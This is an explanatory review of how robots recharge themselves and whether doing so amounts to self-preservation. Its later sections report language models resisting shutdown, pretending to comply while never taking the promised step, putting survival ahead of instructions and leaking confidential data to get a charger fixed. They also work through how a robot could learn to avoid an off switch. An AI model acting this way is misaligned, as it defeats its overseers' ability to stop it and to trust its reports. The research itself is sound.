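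An agent with a homeostatic reward can also learn to prepare for a change. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that received a signal an hour before a dose of alcohol lowered its body temperature. It learned to start warming itself at the signal rather than do nothing, because this kept its temperature closer to the preferred level once the alcohol took effect. If the signal then came without the alcohol, the same response pushed its temperature above the preferred level. A robot that had learned to charge up before a regular long trip could similarly exceed its preferred charge if the trip was cancelled.

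In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) tested whether a frozen network could keep up with food that moved. The simulated agent had one energy level, with a preferred value of 0, and died if that level reached −1 or 1. At each step it could rest or try one of three places, only one of which held food and supplied it 90% of the time. Each step used 0.05 units of energy and each meal supplied 0.12, so an agent starting at 0 had about 20 steps to find food. The food had a 1% chance of moving at each step, so it moved about 20 times in a full run of 2,000 steps.

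An agent that sensed only its current energy survived for long only if the food stayed in one place. Yoshida then gave the agent a network with memory and added its previous action as an input. This version could detect that its last attempt had failed and try somewhere else. It survived much longer, and did better still when it also received its last four energy readings. A comparison agent that received the reward directly as an input learned fastest.

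The weights did not change during these tests, so the agent was using its memory to adjust its behaviour. The Khepera lacked this ability when its lamp stood in the wrong corner. However, the food had also moved during training, so the tests do not show that the agent could cope with a new kind of change.

It also had an easier search than a robot would. Trying another place took one step and used a twentieth of the energy between its preferred level and death. A robot that finds that a charger isn't working has to drive to the next one, which it can do only if it set out with enough charge for both trips.

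## How do robots in use keep themselves charged, and was any of it evolved or learned?

Robots in homes, warehouses and laboratories usually recharge by following a hand-written program. People also tell the robot where the charger is and put a marker or beacon on the charger. Researchers now use learning to decide when the robot charges and to steer its final approach, but none of the systems below has an evolved controller.

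### The designed procedure

Silverman, Nies and colleagues built a docking station for the Pioneer 2DX, a wheeled research robot (*Staying Alive*, 2002). A mechanism on the robot fitted into the station and made the electrical connection. The robot's program monitored the battery voltage, controlled the docking and dealt with errors.

A current system has much the same parts. Open Navigation, a company that develops robot navigation software, publishes a docking program that works with many kinds of robot and charger:

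1. The robot's main program requests a dock, for example because the battery is low.
2. The docking program looks up the dock's position and type in a database.
3. The robot drives to a staging pose, a set position and heading in front of the dock.
4. It detects the dock with its sensors.
5. It drives in, and keeps correcting its estimate of the dock's position on the way.
6. It stops when it detects contact or a charging current, and reports success only once charging has started.

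If any step fails, the robot drives back to the staging pose and tries again. After a set number of retries, it returns a code for the kind of failure. To leave, it backs out to the staging pose and checks that charging has stopped.

This program does not decide when to stop working. *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (Gargani, 2026) describes a robot whose main program interrupts the work when the charge falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold must leave enough charge for the longest trip home, with some to spare. A robot with a map can instead estimate each trip and use Wawerla and Vaughan's rule to decide when to stop working.

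A beacon can partly replace a map. In iRobot's patent *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, the base station sends out homing signals to guide the robot in, and avoidance signals so that the robot doesn't bump into the base while the robot is working.

The last few centimetres of docking are difficult for a robot with two driven wheels. It cannot slide sideways, so it has to correct any sideways error while driving forwards in the little space left. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *High-Precision Docking of Differential-Drive Mobile Robots Through LiDAR and Vision Collaboration*, studied this with a robot that docks at food-service workstations, not chargers. Someone first parks the robot in the right place, and the program stores the sensor readings there. On later visits, a laser scanner measures the distance and angle to the cabinet front, and a camera uses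 a printed marker to find the sideways position. Sideways error still made up 94% of the remaining squared position error.

### How often does docking succeed?

*The Robotarium* (2016) reports that three small robots recharged from wireless chargers about every four minutes. *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity* (2023) gives figures for a robot that docked after exploring or when its battery ran down. The table compares these results with Zhang and Zhang's.

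| Source and setting | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| *The Robotarium*, three runs of up to four hours | 408 | 405 (99%) |
| *Learning to Navigate from Scratch*, small space | 596 | 572 (96%) |
| *Learning to Navigate from Scratch*, large space | 1,023 | 758 (74%) |
| Zhang and Zhang, main test | 111 | 111 (10 needed a second try) |
| Zhang and Zhang, sessions with other software versions or settings | 142 | 121 (85%) |

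The three Robotarium failures happened because a robot's software froze, not because it missed the charger. In the large space, the main cause of failure was wheel slip. The robot estimated its position from the turning of its wheels, and the error grew until its estimate of the dock's position was off by up to a metre. In the small space, it docked before the error became too large, and each docking corrected the estimate.

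That robot was part of a study of learned navigation, but it used a ready-made docking program to recharge, and a person had to plug it in when docking failed. Elfwing had considered a similar compromise for the Cyber Rodents.

Small differences in docking success matter a lot for a robot that works unattended. A robot that docks six times a day will need help about once every 17 days if 99% of its attempts succeed, but more than once a day if 74% do.

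Recharging can also fail at steps other than docking. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that recharged itself during a 16-day deployment and drove 66.6 km. People had to step in twice because a software error stopped the signal that should have sent it to the charger, and once because it missed the dock and shut down. *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026) reports that an underwater vehicle docked 13 times in a row in tests, but aborted an approach in another trial because fish were hiding the markers.

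### Can a robot be guaranteed never to run flat?

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, replace the threshold with a constraint that applies at every moment. The robot follows its task program's commands, with the smallest change that keeps its charge E between a minimum and a maximum. To enforce the limits, they use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive between the limits and zero at either one:

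h = (E_max − E) × (E − E_min)

The constraint lets h fall only in proportion to its current value, so the battery's charge must approach a limit more and more slowly. Suppose the limits are 20% and 90%, and h may fall by at most a tenth of its value per minute. At 40% charge, the battery may lose 3.3 percentage points a minute. At 25% it may lose about 0.5, and at 21% only 0.1. A robot that loses 2 points a minute when it isn't charging must therefore reach a charger before its charge falls below about 35%.

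The wheels change the robot's position, and only the position determines whether it charges. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore apply the same kind of condition a second time, to a combination of h and its rate of change, so the robot sets off in advance. They also assume the battery always drains as fast as it would at full motor power, so the real battery should last longer than the model predicts.

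These conditions alone would let a robot leave the charger after a brief top-up, so a second, softer constraint encourages it to charge fully first. In simulation, this reduced the number of trips and the total time the robot spent away from its task.

Notomista and Egerstedt tested the method on seven physical robots that spread out to watch a 4.5 by 3.5 metre area with wireless chargers along one edge. The measured charge of all seven stayed within the limits. This requirement is stricter than Uchibe and Doya's for the Cyber Rodents, which applied only to an average reward.

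*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a program that uses a robot's remaining energy to limit how far it can be from its charging station. The program maintains a path to the station and moves a reference point along it towards the station as the energy runs down. A further constraint makes the robot follow the point. For example, a robot that uses one unit of energy every 10 metres and has six units left should be at most 60 metres from the station along this path.

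Both guarantees hold only if the model accurately describes how fast the battery drains and where the robot can charge. If a charger breaks and the model isn't updated, the robot will still plan to use it.

### Learning when to recharge

According to *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026), Fragapane and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of papers on planning for mobile robots deal explicitly with battery limits.

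Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, tested whether learning could improve on a fixed charging threshold. They simulated a real company's warehouse with 40 robots and three chargers, using 89 days of its orders. After each delivery, the learning program decided whether the robot should charge and, in most versions, to what level. Its inputs included the robots' battery levels, the queues at the chargers and the number of waiting orders. The researchers trained it on four weeks of orders and tested it on the rest.

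They also tried a hand-written rule for interrupting charging. If orders were waiting and no robot was free, the rule sent charging robots back to work once they had more than 50% charge.

| Charging strategy | Average time per order | With the interruption rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at 20%, up to the best fixed level | 715 seconds | 628 seconds |
| Learned, with a reward for short order times, short queues and free robots | 589 seconds | 582 seconds |
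| Learned, with detailed rewards for good charging decisions | 720 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Learned, with a reward for short order times only | 4,898 seconds | 5,027 seconds |

Without the interruption rule, the best learned strategy was 18% faster than the best fixed threshold, but when both could use the rule, it was only 7% faster. Adding the rule to the fixed threshold gave roughly two thirds of the improvement that learning alone had given.

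The reward for short order times failed badly, even though it was closest to the warehouse's goal. One likely reason is that a single charging decision barely changes an average over thousands of orders, so the program gets little information about which decisions were good. Bischoff and colleagues trained the version with detailed rewards with the interruption rule switched on, and without the rule it did slightly worse than the fixed threshold.

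None of these programs had to learn to avoid running flat, because people had set a rule that a robot at 20% or below always had to charge. Learning improved how well the fleet worked. By the simulation's figures, a 20% charge would keep an unloaded robot moving for about an hour. The warehouse measured 150 by 80 metres, so a robot driving at 1 metre per second could cross it from corner to corner in about four minutes. The simulation left out battery ageing and assumed that batteries charge at a constant rate.

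Robots can also learn the final approach to the dock. The usual method detects features on the dock, estimates the robot's position from them and then plans its movements, so an early mistake affects every later step. *DVDP* (2025) describes a single program trained to turn colour and depth images into docking movements, and reports tests on a real robot. It is meant to help robots that return from long tasks well off the ideal line to the dock.

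### Language models with a docking command

In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has an iRobot base and can dock by itself. The models could check the battery and call a "dock" command, but they did not steer the robot onto the charger.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people who controlled the robot through the same commands. In the longest task, the robot had to fetch butter, deliver it and return to its dock within 15 minutes. Four of the six models each did this in two of five attempts, and the other two never did. These scores are weak evidence about recharging, because each robot started with enough charge and the models mostly struggled with finding places and dealing with people. Grok 4, for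 example, sent the robot to its dock six seconds after announcing a delivery, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter.

During development, the charger malfunctioned while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot with 19% battery left. After two failed attempts, the model recommended that someone check the dock's power and look for obstacles. But it kept receiving the same instruction to redock, and by about the twentieth attempt its replies included mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. Open Navigation's program would have stopped after its set number of retries and returned an error code.

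Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this behaviour in newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. They then deliberately tested models at low charge by leading them to believe that the charger was broken and offering to fix it in exchange for confidential information from a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognising that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but gave away the laptop's location. The same requests were not made to a fully charged robot, so it is unclear whether the low battery made any difference.

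### Is it fair to compare designed and evolved recharging?

Designed docking works in many buildings because people redo part of the setup in each one, mapping the building, putting up the markers and entering the position of every dock. If a dock is moved, the robot doesn't adapt by itself, but a person can enter the new position and reload Open Navigation's database. This is much faster than the 20 generations that Floreano's population needed to adapt after he moved the lamp.

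Floreano and Mondada withheld most of this help to see what behavior would evolve without it. They provided a lamp as a beacon, but the ability to use it had to evolve.

The Khepera stayed near the misplaced lamp until its battery ran out. A designed robot that relied on a beacon would also go to the wrong place if someone moved the beacon, but it could check whether charging had started, try again and call for help.

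The evolved robot, a Khepera, also had an easier target. Zhang and Zhang counted a docking as accurate if the robot stopped within 1 cm of the right position in each direction and within one degree of the right heading. The Khepera only had to touch the 8 cm painted sector, at any angle.

Designed systems handle obstacles better, though. A robot with a map and a route planner can drive around an object on its way to the dock, while Floreano and Mondada's robots mostly failed to reach the charger when obstacles were in the way.

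None of the products and systems described here can be traced to evolved recharging. People designed the signals and rules in the iRobot patent, as Walter did for his tortoises, and wrote Open Navigation's steps by hand. The closest connection is a 2023 study, described by Bischoff and colleagues, in which Lin, Chen and Hsieh used a form of Sarsa to decide how long factory vehicles should stay on their chargers. Sarsa was also one of the learning methods used to teach Cyber Rodents to catch battery packs.

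## Does returning to a charger amount to self-preservation?

Doya and Uchibe put the word "self-preservation" in the title of their 2005 paper on the Cyber Rodents. A docking program that sends a warehouse robot to its charger at 20% also keeps the robot running, yet few people would use the word for that. It can mean at least three things here:

- longer operation for a score, when a robot that runs longer earns more points or leaves more offspring;
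- a drive for charge, when energy itself brings a reward, whatever the robot then does with it;
- resistance to being stopped, when a robot acts against anything that would end its operation, including a person at the off switch.

| Experiment | Why the robots kept recharging | Meaning that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The 1996 Khepera and Seth's simulated version | Controllers that drove for longer scored more | Longer operation for a score |
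| Foragers and trackers | Robots needed charge to mate and reproduce | Longer operation, for offspring |
| Cyber Rodents learning to catch packs | The designers rewarded each capture | A drive, but for captures and not for charge |
| Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents | A reward for eating evolved | A drive for food, even on a full store |
| Agents with a homeostatic reward | Moving closer to a preferred level brought a reward | A drive for charge or nutrients |
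| Docking programs | People wrote the rule | None of them |

None of these experiments shows a robot resisting being stopped, and a drive for charge does not imply that it would. For example, a robot's only reward might be homeostatic, with a drive equal to the squared difference between its charge and a preferred level of 100. Its rewards end when someone switches it off. If it keeps draining to 90 and recharging, staying on from a full battery is worth about −33 points, because each dip in charge loses points. Being off is worth zero, so the robot has no reason to resist. At a charge of 40, it could still earn up to 3,600 points by recharging, so the reward favours reaching the charger before someone switches it off.

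A robot would have to act against a way of being stopped that never came up in its evolution or training to show a general tendency toward self-preservation. For example, a person in a yellow glove could switch off several other robots while the robot watches, and a person in a blue glove could only touch them. If the robot then avoids only the yellow glove, ordinary obstacle avoidance cannot explain its behavior. The experimenters should repeat the test with a remote control and with someone removing the battery, because the robot may have learned only to avoid yellow gloves.

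Researchers could also test why a robot resists being switched off by crediting it with all the points it would have earned while off, and letting it learn that they do this. If the resistance stops, the robot was trying to stay on to earn points. If it continues, the robot has a drive to keep running.

### Survival as a means to other goals

Floreano and Mondada described driving straight, finding the charger and returning on time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". They saw their score as a general criterion of survival, with the robot's body and surroundings determining what it had to do to score well. On this view, designers don't have to build in a wish to survive, because almost any score that accumulates over time will favour robots that keep running longer.

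The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a much broader argument at a 2008 conference. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, and he expects such drives in "sufficiently advanced" systems of any design. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Because the robot can't play while it is off, it will choose actions that keep it on if it chooses whichever actions best serve its goal.

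Later mathematical work supports part of the argument. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that when shutdown is final, avoiding it is best on average under most reward functions. For example, if a robot can end up in any of four final states, one of which is "off", and their rewards are random, "off" will be the best state only one time in four.

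Survival helps with most goals, but not with those that don't require the robot later. In Wawerla and Vaughan's model, for example, a robot whose work quickly loses value should keep working until its battery is flat.

### How well does the Khepera fit the argument?

In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says it does not matter whether a system consists of neural networks or genetic algorithms. The 1996 experiment used both, so it seems a reasonable case to examine. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) says an agent needs a goal, some information, means, room to operate and sufficient intelligence before self-preserving behaviour can emerge, but does not have to be superintelligent.

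None of the inputs to the Khepera's controller carried the score, its supposed goal, which the genetic algorithm used only after the robot had finished driving. Recharging did emerge as a means to a higher score, so the experiment is an example of what Floreano and Mondada had in mind. But the genetic algorithm found that connection through selection over 24,000 trials, and no single controller had to work it out. Describing recharging as one of the "sub-goals created by the agent itself" therefore credits the robot with what the genetic algorithm did.

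The robot also had no input for the 150-step limit and no movement that could postpone it, so selection could not favour resistance to that limit. It evolved to avoid only running out of battery, which it could sense and prevent by recharging.

Omohundro also assumes a system that can predict the effects of its actions to some degree. The Khepera's five hidden units may not have done this, since steering by the light could have been enough to produce the behavior seen in the tests. When Floreano disabled recharging, a robot that treated charge as a means to points should have left the black floor, where it earned nothing. The Khepera stayed, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't treat charge that way, because it had so few steps left.

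He also predicts that systems will acquire resources, including free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. The Khepera did not hoard, since extra visits to the charger would have lowered its score and a full battery could not store more energy. Hoarding helps only if a robot can store what it collects and loses little by spending time collecting it.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space of options its designers gave it to search. This describes the Khepera well, since its network could not sense or affect an off switch. The objection is less convincing for a system that can learn about new parts of its surroundings.

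A learning robot could learn to avoid one particular off switch without any foresight. Suppose a Cyber Rodent catches a pack every 40 steps for a reward of 1, with a discount rate of 0.99, and its program treats every switch-off as the end of all reward. The expected discounted reward from carrying on is then about 2.0. If its usual route passes a person who switches it off half the time, that route is worth about 1.0, while a detour ten steps longer is worth 1.8. Sarsa would gradually raise its estimate for the detour above that for the usual route, provided someone restarted the robot after each switch-off. If the program instead paused learning until the restart, the robot would have no reason to take the detour.

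### Is anything at stake for the robot?

Floreano and Mondada also wrote of "the goals defined by the robot itself". Some researchers influenced by biology deny that such a robot has goals of its own. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) distinguish intrinsic goals, which a system generates, from extrinsic goals, which someone else imposes on it or reads into its behaviour. A thermostat acts as if it had the goal of keeping a room warm, but the goal belongs to whoever installed it.

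Froese and Ziemke argue that adding a hunger signal makes no difference. Their example is a robot by Domenico Parisi with two inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they consider it metaphorical at best to say that the robot drinks because it wants to avoid thirst. An observer supplied the label "thirst", and the network would work the same way if the input had a different label. The same is true of the Khepera's battery reading and Steels's "energy debt".

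Froese and Ziemke argue that a robot lacks a body that depends on its own activity. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared animals with target-seeking torpedoes. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, Jonas argued, but "the organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke call the machine's existence "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". They quote Ezequiel Di Paolo, who had argued earlier that we can only figuratively say that a robot "cares about what it is doing".

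When the Khepera's simulated battery reached zero, the program loaded the next set of weights into the same undamaged robot. A Cyber Rodent with a flat battery stops working, so more depends on its foraging. But it remains a complete robot, and a person can restart it a week later with a fresh battery pack, whereas food cannot revive an animal that has starved to death.

Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents are a harder case, because an agent's existence depends on what it does, and one that fails to eat is likely to disappear permanently. However, the designers wrote the rule that removes it, and its food does not build or repair any part of it. Froese and Ziemke, following Kant, require a system whose parts produce one another. They also require what they call adaptivity, and they admit that building a machine with a full metabolism may be impossible.

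They acknowledge that their argument does not logically prove that meaning depends on a precarious metabolism, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how well the whole theory holds together. *Living systems*, a reply to this school of thought, accepts that organisms have a special two-way relationship with their environments but denies that this justifies talk of purposes. If that is right, metabolism does not explain why an animal has goals of its own, but it would not follow that the Khepera has any.

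The dispute is about whether the robot has any concern for itself, which is a separate question from how it behaves. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by an agent's behavior and make no claim about its intentions. A machine with no concern for itself could still be difficult to switch off.

### Building machines that can be hurt

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent machine should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", based on keeping its internal state within the limits it needs to function. They suggest that, under certain conditions, such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would help it evaluate its actions.

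Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a cut in a robot's skin that threatens the parts inside. The robot could detect the cut and start repairing it. A metal robot with a reliable power supply has little use for such signals. Man and Damasio also expect a vulnerable robot to invent its own ways of protecting itself, so that designers would not have to foresee every danger.

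Their paper cites both the Cyber Rodent work and Froese and Ziemke, and its position falls somewhere between the two. Damage would impair a soft robot's functioning, whereas an empty simulated battery left the Khepera unharmed. But a robot can be easily damaged without producing its own body. A soft robot that never repaired itself would still exist when switched off, and its designers would still have chosen the limits it is built to stay within. Self-repair would bring it closer to Froese and Ziemke's "being by doing".

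Man and Damasio thought such robots would not be dangerous, provided that they could also know what others feel. They suggested two rules: feel good, and feel empathy. Tom Siegfried, who wrote the Science News article, found this "a bit optimistic". He pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics ranked a robot's self-protection below protecting and obeying people.

Empathy also might not make a robot easier to stop. A care robot that shares its patients' distress and expects them to suffer without it would have a reason to stay switched on. Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh is more hopeful, arguing in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that properly designed self-preservation need not endanger people.

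### Survival first, human tasks later

Doya and Taniguchi propose that agents should learn to survive and reproduce before people give them tasks, which goes further than adding self-preservation to a useful machine. A robot would first learn to find energy, avoid danger and reproduce, guided by innate behaviours and basic rewards. It would then explore, building skills and a model of the world. People would teach it tasks only after that, using additional "social rewards", much as they train animals or educate children.

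For software, they define survival as continued use and reproduction as the spread of copies. They concede that the approach is an indirect way to achieve any well-defined task and "may appear like a daydream". They still think it is the surest way to build autonomous agents with human-level flexibility, and they expect shortcuts that animals never had, such as copying learned skills between robots over the internet.

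They also see an advantage for safety. An agent that has grown up among others and needs to survive might not need explicit instructions, such as not to destroy itself or do things that others hate. The article does not discuss what should happen when people want to switch such an agent off.

The order of training matters because a social reward has to outweigh the rewards the agent already has. The Cyber Rodent in the earlier example could expect about 2.0 from carrying on, so a social reward of 3 would be enough to make it drive to the off switch. If the robot improves until it catches a pack every 20 steps, carrying on is worth about 4.5, and the same social reward is no longer enough. Its trainers would have to keep raising the reward as the robot became more capable, without necessarily knowing how much it expected from staying on.

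Defining survival as continued use gives software a reason to be helpful, which is attractive, but also a reason to hide its faults and make itself hard to replace.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a general agent driven to preserve itself may be especially dangerous. In its account, this goal would arise mainly as a means to other goals, as Omohundro argued, but people might also build it in on purpose, either because they would welcome the replacement of humanity or because they want a more human-like machine to interact with. Doya and Taniguchi wanted flexible intelligence instead, but the resulting agent would also have self-preservation as a built-in goal.

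Doya later co-wrote an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others that points in a different direction. *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies* (Doya, Ema and colleagues, 2022) calls the creation of autonomous agents "a fascinating and controversial issue" and includes loss of control among the risks of AI. It proposes, among other things, that people stop giving AI agents explicit goals and have them keep learning what people prefer.

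A result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, shows why uncertainty about its goal could give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot is certain that its job is worth 10 points to its owner, who wrongly switches it off 5% of the time. Leaving the switch alone is worth 9.5 points on average, compared with 10 for disabling it. Now suppose the robot thinks the job is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and its owner makes the right decision 95% of the time. Disabling the switch is then worth zero on average, while leaving it alone is worth 4.5, because the owner usually stops the job when it would do harm. A robot that has learned from the start that its own survival is good is like the certain robot.

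By 2026 researchers had evidence about self-preservation from language models, though not from recharging robots. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person let the model make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up computing power. The models could act through simulated tools. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation only if the model worked against an outcome its user needed. By that standard, a robot that returns to its charger with its owner's approval is not showing self-preservation.

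The models did so in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43% of these cases the model appeared to comply in the conversation, but the tool log showed that it had never taken the step it promised to take or claimed to have taken. The models sometimes cited their own fate and sometimes the task, though their stated reasons may not be what drives their behaviour. The researchers also built pressures towards self-preservation into many of the scenarios, so these rates do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

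*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) used a setting closer to foraging, in which agents gather resources to stay alive in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape. It reports that agents could put survival ahead of explicit task instructions, although nobody had programmed them to preserve themselves. It calls this a survival instinct, but a model trained on human writing may also be playing a character who wants to live. Zhang and colleagues note that such role-play can still cause real harm once the model has tools.

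These results weaken the assumption that leaving survival out of the design is enough to prevent resistance. The studies do not test Doya and Taniguchi's proposal, because none compares agents first trained to survive with otherwise similar agents trained on human tasks from the start.
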